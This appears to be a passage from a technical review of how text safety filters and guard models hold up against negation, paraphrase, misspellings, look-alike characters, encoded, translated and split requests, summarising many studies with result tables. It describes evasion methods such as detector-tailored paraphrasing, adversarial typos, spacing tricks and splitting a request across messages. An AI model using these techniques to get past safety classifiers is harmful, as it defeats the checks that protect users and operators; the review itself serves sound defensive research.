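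Later embedding models still have trouble with negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with its own negation. People had rated the paraphrase 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Of nine embedding models, eight placed the original closer to its negation, and the ninth gave a tie. Five of the nine results were:

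| Embedding model | Cosine with paraphrase | Cosine with negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-large | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The polar bear sentence is harder than most. When Cao repeated the comparison on many sentences with close paraphrases, eight models placed the paraphrase nearer to the original sentence than the negation 77 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An operator also can't reuse one model's similarity threshold for another, because the same cosine can mean different things in different models. The E5 models gave values between 0.6 and 1 even for pairs that people considered unrelated or nearly so.

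Other small edits have a similar effect. In *Focus On Facts* (2026), a small embedding model gave an average similarity of 0.83 to texts that restated the same facts and 0.99 to texts that kept most of the wording but changed one fact. After contrastive training on such examples, the averages were 0.98 and 0.95, so the restatements then scored higher, but only by 0.03. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), one long sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a slightly more emphatic version and 0.98 to a negated version.

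These comparisons make embeddings look less sensitive to negation than they are. Negating a sentence usually means adding a word or two, while paraphrasing it means replacing many, so the two edits differ in size as well as in meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared ordinary reversals with ordinary restatements and found that the reversal moved the embedding less in all 180 cases. In a factorial experiment, which varied edit size and meaning separately, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Real paraphrases do replace many words, however, so a filter may still place a harmless text that differs from a blocked one by a "not" closer to the blocked text than a thorough paraphrase of it.

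How much this matters depends on how the classifier uses the embedding. Cosine similarity applies the same formula to every position, but some positions may carry more information about negation than others. Cao measured how much each position helped to tell paraphrases from negations and gave the useful ones more weight. On a harder test, models had to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates with negations and antonyms. Weights learned from 200 examples raised average accuracy from 59 to 74 percent. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found a similar result in a model that matches text with images. Adding "not" shifted the text embedding by 31 percent of its length, in a fairly consistent direction, but the system lost this signal when it compared only similarities.

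A logistic regression on an embedding can learn to detect negation by giving more weight to the relevant dimensions, if its training data contain suitable examples, but a filter that blocks everything within a fixed distance of known bad texts can't. The choice of embedding model also matters, because models differ in how well they separate inserted negations from inserted words that don't change the meaning (*Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, 2026).

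Word counts also handle negation poorly. "Please send me the newsletter" and "Please do not send me the newsletter" have a bag-of-words cosine of 0.85. Many stop-word lists include "do" and "not", and removing those words raises the cosine to 1. If the classifier keeps "not", the word adds the same amount to the score regardless of what it negates.

### Guard models that change their verdict

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models and found that rewording a text often changed the models' judgments, even though guard models are much larger than the encoders behind most sentence embeddings. The study reworded a chatbot's answers, not the users' requests, so it is evidence about filters on a chatbot's output.

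In one example, a guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The word "unsafe" may have lowered the score. In a test of hand-written refusals, Llama Guard's average score stayed above 0.95 for every wording, but after some user prompts, a single refusal's score differed from that of the reference wording by more than 0.9. Probes can also be sensitive to phrasing.

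To test this on a larger scale, Pinneri and Louizos prompted a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to rephrase texts from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language, without changing their meaning or tone. They then used the same model to check whether each new version kept the original meaning, and discarded those that failed the check.

The judge was not very reliable. On 1,379 sentence pairs with human ratings, only 64 percent of the pairs it accepted had a human similarity of at least 0.8. Requiring a probability of at least 0.95 raised that share to 83 percent, but the judge then found fewer than 15 percent of the pairs that met that standard of similarity. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be correct because the paraphrase changed the meaning. The study lists "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in", although the original also shuts out people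 who are authorised.

The main measure, the label flip rate, is the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase crosses the 0.5 threshold. Texts with more paraphrases have more chances to flip. Pinneri and Louizos calculated the rate separately for texts that the guard model first scored as confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, or confidently safe (0.75 and above). Fewer than 1 percent of the confidently safe texts flipped, compared with 36 to 75 percent of the confidently unsafe ones, depending on the model. Flips from unsafe to safe are more dangerous because they let through answers that the guard model would have blocked. Round figures such as 50, 60 and 75 percent suggest that the confidently unsafe group contained few texts for some models, so the exact rates are uncertain.

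### Training for consistent verdicts

Pinneri and Louizos then used the paraphrase sets to train the guard models, without any new human labels. If p₁ to pₙ are the safety scores of the n versions of a text, the method computes one target score p̂ for the whole set and minimises the average distance from it:

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

Choosing the target is the difficult part. Suppose the guard model gives five versions of an answer safety scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.41, so training towards it would raise the scores of the three versions the model rates as clearly unsafe. The researchers instead convert the scores to log-odds and check whether they have a long tail on one side. If a few versions score much safer than the rest, as in this example, the target is the 25th percentile, or 0.15. If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores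 are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th.

Training towards the mean produced fewer flips in most comparisons, but largely because it pushed scores up towards "safe". It also lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate benchmark of chatbot answers with human safety labels. The researchers' rule reduced flips and usually raised accuracy. The average flip rate in the table weights the three groups of texts equally, and all figures are percentages.

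| Guard model | Confidently unsafe texts that flipped before training | Average flip rate, before → after | Accuracy on BeaverTails, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 44.5 → 24.7 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 50.9 → 18.2 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 27.9 → 9.1 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 28.4 → 15.2 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
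| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 29.8 → 15.7 | 47.7 → 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 35.0 → 6.5 | 48.0 → 49.1 |

A guard model can be consistent and still wrong. After training, the smaller ShieldGemma had the lowest flip rate of any model, yet it classified fewer than half of the BeaverTails answers correctly.

The flip rates also depend on which texts fall into each of the three groups. Pinneri and Louizos tried temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds score by a constant. They fitted a constant of 5 for ShieldGemma, which turns a score of 0.20 into 0.43. The text is still classified as unsafe, but now counts as ambiguous instead of confidently unsafe. Temperature scaling can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, yet it cut ShieldGemma's flip rate among ambiguous texts from 50 to 3 percent. Part of the improvement from consistency training may have the same cause, though the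 changes in accuracy show that the training also changed some verdicts.

The training and the main test used paraphrases from the same language model, which could favour the trained guard models. As a stricter test, the researchers rewrote answers in styles absent from the training data, including legal jargon and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe answers fell for all six guard models, in one case from 85 to 27 percent, but flips among confidently safe answers became more common for three of the six. Between 56 and 82 percent of the ambiguous answers still flipped. None of these tests used text deliberately reworded to get past the guard model.

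### Paraphrases aimed at the classifier

*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia et al., 2026) tests deliberate evasion in requests to image generators. Its detector, HyPE, uses embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space with much more room far from the centre than ordinary space has. The encoder tends to place harmless prompts near the centre and sexual or violent ones further out. HyPE learns one parameter from harmless prompts, the radius that encloses most of them, and flags any prompt outside it.

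The attack used paraphrasing models based on GPT-2, an early language model, to rewrite prompts in another style. It queried each detector separately and used the outputs to tailor the paraphrases to that detector. A strength setting controlled the proportion of each prompt that was paraphrased. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each detector caught in ViSU, a test set of 5,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

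| Detector | Unaltered | 40% paraphrase strength | 60% paraphrase strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPE | 98 | 67 | 58 |
| NSFW-Classifier | 80 | 65 | 57 |
| Latent Guard | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| DiffGuard | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Detoxify | 26 | 0 | 0 |

Maljkovic and colleagues conclude that HyPE is the most robust of the five. But on ViSU it caught only slightly more paraphrased prompts than NSFW-Classifier, and its detection rate fell by a larger proportion. Its advantage there was that it produced fewer false positives. At 40 percent strength, 97 percent of its flags were correct, compared with 65 percent for NSFW-Classifier. Since half of the prompts are harmless, these figures imply that HyPE flagged about 2 percent of the harmless prompts and NSFW-Classifier about 35 percent.

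HyPE did clearly better on a larger set of 56,000 harmful prompts. The attack succeeded against it in 27 percent of cases at 40 percent strength and 32 percent at 60 percent strength, compared with 82 and 85 percent against NSFW-Classifier. On a third set, of 340 prompts, the attack succeeded against HyPE in 51 and 65 percent of cases, but HyPE had already missed about a third of those prompts before anyone reworded them.

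The researchers were testing their own method, HyPE, which also had the advantage of training on harmless prompts from ViSU, the source of one of the three test sets. GPT-2 is a weak paraphraser by current standards, so some of the rewritten prompts may no longer have been harmful. The comparison also included no classifier based on word counts, so it can't show whether dense representations withstand paraphrase better than sparse ones.

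### The same task with word counts and embeddings

*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison of the two representations, from accounting. It studied programs that sort purchase records into product categories by assigning each record a standard code, using 1.26 million records from the state governments of California and Washington. A typical record is a short description such as "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT".

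Organisations often buy the same things repeatedly, so when Gupta split the records at random into training and test data, about 60 percent of the test descriptions also occurred in the training data. He therefore measured accuracy separately on repeated and novel descriptions. One of his methods copies the code of the most similar training description. He ran it once with TF-IDF vectors and once with sentence embeddings from MiniLM, a small model, using the same data and scoring so that only the representation changed.

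| Records | Representation | Accuracy on repeated text (%) | Accuracy on novel text (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | TF-IDF | 53.0 | 29.2 | 23.8 |
| California | Embeddings | 53.9 | 34.8 | 19.1 |
| Washington | TF-IDF | 95.9 | 73.9 | 22.0 |
| Washington | Embeddings | 96.3 | 76.6 | 19.6 |

The embeddings made almost no difference on repeated text, where both methods can find a verbatim match. On novel text they added 5.6 points in California and 2.7 in Washington, but most of the gap remained. A second method, which compares each description with the average vector of every category, showed the same pattern. Embeddings may have helped more in California because its descriptions are much shorter, with a median of 19 characters, so two descriptions of similar products often have few words in common.

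A novel description may refer to a product the program has never seen rather than paraphrase a familiar one, in which case knowing synonyms would be of limited use. California's buyers also sometimes gave identical descriptions different codes, so no program that reads only the description could score above 79.4 percent on those records. And there are thousands of product codes, whereas a content filter usually has two labels, but the number of categories seems to have little effect on the gap. For naive Bayes on the California records, the gap shrank only from 24.1 to 20.6 points when Gupta replaced the 13,399 detailed codes with 56 broad ones.

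The scoring method mattered about as much as the representation. On novel text from California, naive Bayes with TF-IDF reached 31.9 percent, ahead of both the TF-IDF lookup and a fine-tuned DistilBERT, which scored 29.6 percent. On Washington's longer product titles, DistilBERT scored 78.5 percent and naive Bayes 69.4 percent. Gupta founded the company that sells a product of this kind, but others can check the figures because the benchmark uses public data and he has released the code. Direct comparisons on prompt injections and jailbreaks are needed to show whether safety filters behave more like the California or the Washington records.

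## Misspelled, split and look-alike characters

A writer who hits a neighbouring key may type "pilks" for "pills". An encoder can learn what synonyms mean from ordinary text, but most misspellings rarely or never appear in a classifier's training data. How much of the original word is preserved depends on the classifier's front end, which splits text into units before any vectors are computed.

### One misspelled word, four front ends

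| Front end | "pills" | One interior letter changed | Spaces between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 1 feature | 0 left | 0 left |
| Character trigrams | 5 features | 2 left | 0 left |
| Subword tokeniser | 1 token | 2 or 3 rarer tokens | 5 single-letter tokens |
| Byte-level model | 5 bytes | 4 unchanged | 5 unchanged, 4 spaces added |

A classifier that uses a word list doesn't count a misspelling that isn't on the list. In the spam filter described earlier, changing "pills" to "pilks" in "Order cheap pills" removes the 2.1 that "pills" added to the score. That leaves 0.4, or a spam probability of 0.60.

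Character n-grams preserve part of a misspelled word. If underscores mark the start and end of each word, "_pills_" contains five trigrams, or runs of three characters: _pi, pil, ill, lls and ls_. The misspelling "_pilks_" contains _pi, pil, ilk, lks and ks_. Two of the five match, so the trigram vectors have a cosine similarity of 2/5, or 0.40, while the one-hot vectors of the two words have a cosine similarity of 0.

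Each character belongs to at most n of a text's n-grams, so changing one character destroys at most n of them. Swapping two neighbouring letters can destroy n + 1. A word of L letters has L trigrams, counting the boundary marks. Changing an interior letter leaves L − 3 of them, so "medication" would keep seven of its ten. Putting spaces between all the letters of "pills" leaves none of its trigrams, because each one contains two adjacent letters and the spaces separate every pair.

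Suppose the filter had spread the weight of "pills" evenly over its five trigrams, at 0.42 each. The misspelled message would then keep 0.84 of the 2.1 and score 1.24, a probability of 0.78. A real filter couldn't divide the weight so evenly, because "ill" also occurs in "will" and "bill", and "pil" in "pillow". Longer n-grams are more specific, but one changed letter can destroy more of them. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) notes that character n-grams also withstand misspellings meant to hide who wrote a text, while word-based models are vulnerable to them.

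### How subword tokenisers cut an unknown word

Three subword tokenisers are in common use, and they can cut the same word differently. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts from single characters. During training, it repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new piece until the vocabulary is full. It then cuts a new word by applying the same merges in the order it learned them.

WordPiece, which BERT uses, also builds its vocabulary by merging pieces, but it favours pairs that occur together more often than the frequencies of their parts would suggest. It splits a word from left to right, taking the longest piece in its vocabulary each time. Unigram, the tokeniser of the multilingual model mT5, starts with a large set of candidate pieces, estimates a probability for each, and discards those whose removal least lowers the probability of the training text. It then splits a word into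 the pieces whose probabilities have the highest product.

The example below uses an invented vocabulary that contains "pills" as a whole word and various shorter pieces.

| Tokeniser | How it cuts "pilks" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | The longest piece from the left is "pil", and the next is "ks" | pil + ks |
| BPE | It joins "i" and "l", then adds "k", because "milk" and "silk" made that an early merge | p + ilk + s |
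| Unigram | It compares the products of the probabilities | pil + k + s |

For Unigram, the assumed probabilities in the example are 0.0005 for "pil", 0.01 for "k" and 0.05 for "s", and their product is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. If "ks" has a probability of 0.0002, the product for the WordPiece cut is 1 × 10⁻⁷.

In all three cases, the classifier loses the token "pills", whose vector reflects many sentences about medicine, and instead gets pieces that occur mostly in words like "pilot", "milk" and "thanks". A transformer can still use the neighbouring words "order" and "cheap". If a misspelling was common in its pretraining text, it may also have learned what the pieces mean together.

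A look-alike letter can do more damage than a typo. BERT's WordPiece replaces a word with a single "unknown" token if the word contains a character outside its vocabulary. RoBERTa's BPE avoids this by building tokens from bytes, but the look-alike letter still splits the word into rare pieces.

A byte-level model processes text as bytes, one for each English letter and two for a Cyrillic look-alike, rather than as words or subwords from a fixed vocabulary. Nothing is out of vocabulary, but the model still has to learn from examples that two similar byte strings can mean the same thing. Byte sequences are also several times longer than subword sequences, which makes the model slower unless it shortens them.

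### One typo against BERT

Dense vectors alone give little protection against misspellings. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) trained four classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews. All four used dense embeddings but had different front ends. Three were LSTMs, an older type of neural network that processes a sentence in order, and the fourth was a fine-tuned BERT.

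A program then searched for the most damaging typos. It could add, drop or replace a letter or swap two adjacent letters, but only inside words of at least four letters that were not stop words. For each review, it tried every permitted edit, stopping if one changed the classifier's prediction. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Classifier and front end | Unaltered | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
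| LSTM, whole words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| LSTM, words and characters | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| LSTM, characters only | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| BERT, subword pieces | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

Human readers found that 48 of 50 misclassified reviews had kept their sentiment after the edits. Classifiers that used characters or subwords lost the most accuracy, even though the remaining part of a misspelled word might be expected to help them.

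The explanation is that they gave the search program more to work with. There are about 200 ways to add one letter inside "beautiful". For the whole-word LSTM nearly all of them produce the same unknown word, so if the first one fails, the others will too. BERT receives different pieces from different misspellings, and the program needs only one that works. Pruthi and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call sensitivity, averaged over sentences:

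S = number of distinct inputs that reach the classifier / number of edits tried

These results are for an attacker with unlimited attempts, which Pruthi and colleagues call the worst case. An accidental typo, or a deliberate one by a sender who can't query the filter, would do far less harm on average. The experiment compares closed vocabularies with open ones, and it can't be used to rank sparse against dense representations because even the whole-word LSTM used embeddings.

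Repeatedly adding misspelled reviews that had fooled BERT to its training data raised its accuracy after one edit only from 45.8 to 47.0 percent. Putting a separate word recogniser in front of BERT worked much better. The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. A small LSTM then predicts the intended word from this representation and the rest of the sentence. Swapping two interior letters does not change the representation, so swaps had no effect on the best version.

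BERT's accuracy after one edit depended on how the recogniser handled words outside its 10,000-word vocabulary. Accuracy was 68.0 percent when unrecognised words were passed through unchanged, 73.0 percent when a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary was consulted, and 75.0 percent when they were replaced with "a". The larger vocabulary produced fewer wrong words (6.9 percent against 10.6 percent), but replacing every unrecognised word with "a" left the search program fewer distinct inputs to try.

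In a content filter, replacing unrecognised words with "a" would remove new slang and unfamiliar product names from the message, just as a word-count vector omits out-of-vocabulary words. Pruthi and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when they tested BERT on recognising paraphrases. The replacement rule lowered its accuracy on unaltered text from 89 to 84 percent because the rule changed correctly spelled names.

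### Filters for social media

Two studies from 2022 tested similar changes on the kind of text that platforms moderate. *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) compared two BERT-based classifiers (NULI and Vradivchev), an ensemble of older neural networks (MIDAS), a list of offensive words, and Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. The table shows the percentage of 240 offensive tweets that each detected.

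| Classifier | Unaltered | Space after every character | All spaces removed, one friendly word added |
|---|---|---|---|
| NULI | 61 | 67 | 61 |
| Vradivchev | 69 | 61 | 55 |
| MIDAS | 66 | 15 | 2 |
| Perspective API | 68 | 66 | 30 |
| Word list | 54 | 54 | 54 |

The word list lost none of its detection ability, while MIDAS, the neural ensemble, lost almost all of it. Rusert and colleagues attribute the difference to a preprocessing step that finds word boundaries, which the word list and both BERT classifiers included but MIDAS lacked. Adding such a step to MIDAS reduced its loss in the last column from 64 to 33 points. Look-alike letters reduced detection by 37 points on average, and mapping them back to standard letters cut that loss to 7.

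Rusert and colleagues had more success with substitutes that people already used. They collected 8.5 million deleted tweets that existing classifiers had not flagged and trained word vectors on them. A program used the vectors to choose replacements for words in offensive tweets and tested its choices on a different classifier from the one it was trying to evade. Detection fell by 11 to 46 points. Some replacements were spelling variants and others were different words, so a simple table of characters could not reverse them. But people judged that only 31 of 50 altered tweets from a second dataset fully kept their meaning.

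The other study, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, tried to make the word vectors themselves tolerant of misspelling. Its task was to find engagement bait, Facebook posts that beg for likes or comments. The method, Continuous Word2Vec (CW2V), starts by comparing a word's spelling with a few hundred reference words. For two different words, the similarity is:

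similarity = length of the shorter word / number of edits needed to turn one into the other

If "pillow" is a reference word, "pills" gets 5/2, or 2.5, in that position, and "pilks" gets 5/3, or 1.67. The misspelling changes most of these numbers only a little, whereas it would change a one-hot vector completely. CW2V then trains on neighbouring words as word2vec does, with these lists of similarities as its input.

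For the test, the researchers altered every word of more than two letters with one of ten kinds of change, such as typos, inserted spaces and look-alike letters. They also tried cleaning the text first, with rules that removed characters inserted between letters and replaced look-alikes with the letters they resemble. As input to a logistic regression, they used average vectors from either CW2V or fastText, which builds word vectors from character n-grams. The table gives ROC-AUC.

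| Representation | Cleaning first | Unaltered posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | No | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| fastText, 5,000 posts | No | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| fastText, 5,000 posts | Yes | 0.763 | 0.723 |
| CW2V | Yes | 0.704 | 0.673 |

The study's summary compares CW2V, which fell from 0.70 to 0.67, with n-gram embeddings, which fell from 0.76 to 0.64, but only the CW2V figures include cleaning. With the same cleaning, fastText lost only slightly more than CW2V and remained more accurate on altered posts, so cleaning explains most of CW2V's apparent advantage. A fastText model trained on 10,000 posts scored highest, at 0.792 before the changes and 0.751 after them, so a dense representation built from character n-grams beat a fine-tuned transformer on this task.

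### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews tests in which more recent transformers still lost accuracy on corrupted text, although GPT-4, a model from 2023, came close to human tolerance of misspellings. A chatbot may therefore be able to understand a misspelled request that the smaller classifier filtering its input misses.

In *Baszta* (2026), six kinds of surface change lowered a Polish safety classifier's macro-F1 from 0.496 to 0.405 on 520 prompts. About 9 percent of its predictions changed, and cleaning the text recovered 6.9 of the 9 points of macro-F1 lost. The effect was much smaller than Pruthi and colleagues found for BERT, probably because *Baszta* did not use a program to search for the most damaging edit to each prompt. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a RoBERTa detector of AI-written text. The detector coped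 well with paraphrases, but its detection rate fell from 100 to 59 percent when look-alikes replaced a fifth of the characters.

Some probes use the activations at only one position in the prompt, so a typo, a capital letter or a missing full stop near that position can change the result even if the underlying model handles the text well. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes that combine several positions, and those that weighted positions by attention or took the strongest signal were the most robust. The study also retrained single-position probes on random combinations of typos, capitals and punctuation, which changes only the probe's weights in the deployed system.

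### One close pair of embeddings

*On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks* (Mashaido and Das, 2026) argues that a detector can be almost perfectly accurate and still depend on fragile embeddings. The researchers made four classes of text with 10,000 examples each. The first contained clean sentences, two others had instructions before or after such sentences, and the fourth contained obfuscated text that mixed look-alike letters, invisible characters, stray punctuation and fragments of instructions.

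Three fine-tuned encoders from the BERT family classified the texts with 99.3 or 99.4 percent accuracy. In the final layer of one of them, DistilBERT, the average distance between clean and obfuscated texts was 24.3, but the closest pair was only 1.02 apart. Mashaido and Das call this "latent embedding collapse" and conclude that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a robust representation.

That conclusion is plausible, but the minimum distance of 1.02 is weak evidence for it. With 10,000 texts in each class, there are 100 million clean–obfuscated pairs, and a single unusual text can produce a small minimum. The clean sentences also came from templates, so their embeddings lie close together, with an average distance of 1.71. A distance of 1.02 therefore shows that at least one obfuscated text lies among the clean ones, but not how many do.

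The spread of the distances allows a rough estimate. The average of 24.34 has a standard deviation of 4.51. Suppose a share q of the obfuscated texts lies among the clean texts, about 1.71 from them on average, and all the others lie at one larger distance. Then:

√( q / (1 − q) ) = 4.51 / (24.34 − 1.71) = 0.20

This gives a q of about 4 percent. DistilBERT misclassified 0.7 percent of all texts, which would be 2.8 percent of the obfuscated class if all the errors were in that class. The texts in the clean cluster may therefore be mostly DistilBERT's ordinary errors, although Mashaido and Das describe the predictions for these texts as correct. Their program applied the changes at random, so it may have altered some of these texts very little.

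The 99 percent accuracy is also weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because the encoders were trained on the same kinds of obfuscation, in sentences from the same templates. A detector could do well on such data by flagging unusual characters, regardless of the text's meaning. Holding one kind of change out of training would test robustness more directly. Mashaido and Das also claim that larger encoders don't solve the problem, but they report distances only for DistilBERT and compare the others using two-dimensional plots.

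### Tolerance built into the front end

Developers can replace the fixed tokeniser with one that learns how to group characters. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a byte-level model that Google's Jigsaw unit built for its toxicity service. It uses an architecture called Charformer, which forms candidate blocks of one, two, three and four bytes around each position and condenses each block into a vector. A scoring function rates the four blocks, and the model converts the ratings to weights that add up to 1. The vector for position i is then a weighted sum:

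x̂ᵢ = P₁ᵢx₁ᵢ + P₂ᵢx₂ᵢ + P₃ᵢx₃ᵢ + P₄ᵢx₄ᵢ

Here x₃ᵢ, for example, is the vector of the three-byte block at position i, and P₃ᵢ is its weight. The model then averages neighbouring positions, which halves the sequence length and makes the transformer layers faster. Fine-tuning can adjust the scoring function, so the grouping can adapt to new spellings.

Lees and colleagues tested this on English comments in which a program altered between 0 and 50 percent of the letters, replacing them with readable substitutes or sometimes deleting vowels. At a 30 percent rate, a five-letter word has only a 17 percent chance of staying intact. The byte-level model's ROC-AUC was about the same as its competitors' on unaltered comments and higher at every other rate, but all the models got worse as the rate rose.

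The researchers then fine-tuned two models on comments altered at the 30 percent rate. The byte-level model recovered its original ROC-AUC of 86.0 out of 100, while a small mT5 reached 84.5, 2.1 points below its original score. A byte-level front end therefore helped most when the model also trained on altered text. Every substitute came from the same fixed dictionary, so the recovery may not extend to changes outside it.

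The byte-level model had no advantage on ordinary English. Its ROC-AUC on comments from Perspective's live English traffic was 0.977, compared with 0.982 for a BERT model whose subword vocabulary Jigsaw had built from online comments. Jigsaw launched a larger version of the byte-level model in December 2021, but only for ten new languages, and English kept its existing model at that point. Jigsaw is now closing Perspective API. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and users will get no direct help moving to another tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for researchers who relied on the service for measurement.

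Newer byte-level language models, such as Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, save computation by grouping predictable bytes into longer patches. They are general language models, so judging their value for content filtering requires giving them the same safety training as subword classifiers and testing both on the same altered texts.

Meta made a smaller change in Prompt Guard 2, a pair of fine-tuned DeBERTa classifiers from 2025 that detect prompt injections and jailbreaks. It modified their subword tokeniser. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for the larger version, says the modified tokeniser resists inserted spaces and broken-up tokens. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes a wider security system that includes the classifiers, calls this "hardened tokenization" but doesn't explain how it works.

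At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the larger version caught 97.5 percent of English attacks in Meta's private test, compared with 21.2 percent for the first Prompt Guard. Meta attributes the gain to a new loss function that penalises overconfident scores on harmless prompts. The model card gives no separate result for the tokeniser or for altered text. The larger version appears to be no slower than the first, since both took 92.4 milliseconds per text. Meta tells developers on its *Prompt Guard* page to move to the new version, but warns in the model card that attackers may still find ways around it.

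## Requests that the model must decode, translate or reassemble

"Commandez des pilules pas chères" is French for "Order cheap pills". A chatbot trained on many languages can respond to either sentence, but the French one contains none of the words in an English spam filter's vocabulary. A similar problem occurs when a sender encodes a message or splits it into parts for the chatbot to reassemble, because the filter classifies the text as sent, while the chatbot responds to the decoded or reassembled message.

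### What the filter has left to score

When a message contains no words that a word-count filter knows, its score is just the filter's bias. The bias was negative in the earlier spam example, so the message passes. A filter trained mostly on harmful text could have a positive bias and would then block every message without known words, whether it is a French advert for pills, a Korean weather report or an encoded shopping list. An operator whose users all write in English might accept that, but on an international service the filter would block whole languages.

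Character n-grams help a little between related languages. "Pills" and "pilules" share two trigrams, _pi and pil, which gives them a cosine of 2 / (√5 × √7), or 0.34. But English and Korean share no letters, and replacing every letter of a message removes all its original trigrams.

An embedding model returns a vector for any string, even one it has not learned to interpret. The classifier therefore still scores an encoded message, but the score has little to do with the content. A program can check whether a word-count vector is all zeros, but an embedding has no equivalent sign that the model could not interpret the text. Translated requests are easier to handle than encoded ones because developers can train a multilingual encoder on pairs of translated sentences, just as they train encoders on paraphrases.

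A request split into parts may still contain every word in plain English. Rearranging whole words within a message does not change a word-count score. But if the filter scores each message separately, "order", "cheap" and "pills" score −1.0, −0.1 and 0.6 when sent one at a time, compared with 2.5 when sent together. Scoring the whole conversation at once adds the words' weights together again. Harmless text around the parts also weakens the signal, because it dilutes a scaled word-count vector and is averaged into many embeddings.

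### Detecting an encoding without decoding it

Encoded text usually has unusual character statistics, so a filter can often detect it without decoding it. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) divide the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. Encoded text rarely contains the common strings that byte-pair encoding merges into long tokens, so the tokeniser cuts it into many short pieces. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, one 613-character passage took 128 tokens in English and 294 after a simple cipher, or 4.8 and 2.1 characters per token. The best threshold for that tokeniser was 2.92. The check adds almost no computation because a chatbot has to tokenise the prompt anyway.

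Zychlinski and Kainan tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. Accuracy was between 99.7 and 99.9 percent for all four tokenisers. They chose the thresholds using the same prompts, although a single threshold leaves little room for overfitting.

Encoded versions made up five sixths of the test, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of false positives. The separate results for each encoding allow an estimate. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, accuracy was 99.6 percent for four of the five encodings, each compared with the same ordinary prompts. The identical figures suggest that nearly all the errors were ordinary prompts that the filter wrongly flagged every time. Since each comparison used equal numbers of encoded and ordinary prompts, an error rate of 0.4 percent would then mean a false positive rate of about 0.8 percent, or 8,000 mistakes per million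 ordinary prompts. The rate could be higher on a service where people often paste in serial numbers or data files.

Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token. To distinguish them from encoded English, Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokeniser, from the older model GPT-2, which often splits one Chinese character into several tokens. Each of these tokens produces at least one character when decoded alone, so the decoded tokens are longer in total than the original text. For text in Latin letters, the two lengths are equal. They did not test encoded messages in Chinese or Arabic. For prompts that are only partly encoded, they apply the threshold to a short window of tokens that moves through the text.

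These statistics don't show whether the hidden message is harmful. A low ratio could come from a puzzle, program data or a dangerous request, so the operator must block all such inputs, decode them or pass them to a more capable model. The method also misses requests that are translated or split into parts, because these consist of ordinary words.

### One embedding filter, three kinds of altered prompt

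*Reflex-Guard*, the filter that uses frozen BGE embeddings, performed very differently on three families of altered harmful prompts. These tests used gradient boosting, a classifier that adds up the results of many small decision trees.

| Kind of change | Prompts | Caught at threshold 0.25 | Caught at threshold 0.03 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless characters added | 60 | 100% | 100% | 0.79 |
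| Encoded, then decoded by the filter | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.63 |
| Encoded, without decoding | 100 | 7% | not reported | 0.09 |
| Divided and placed in a harmless frame | 60 | 0% | 100% | 0.05 |

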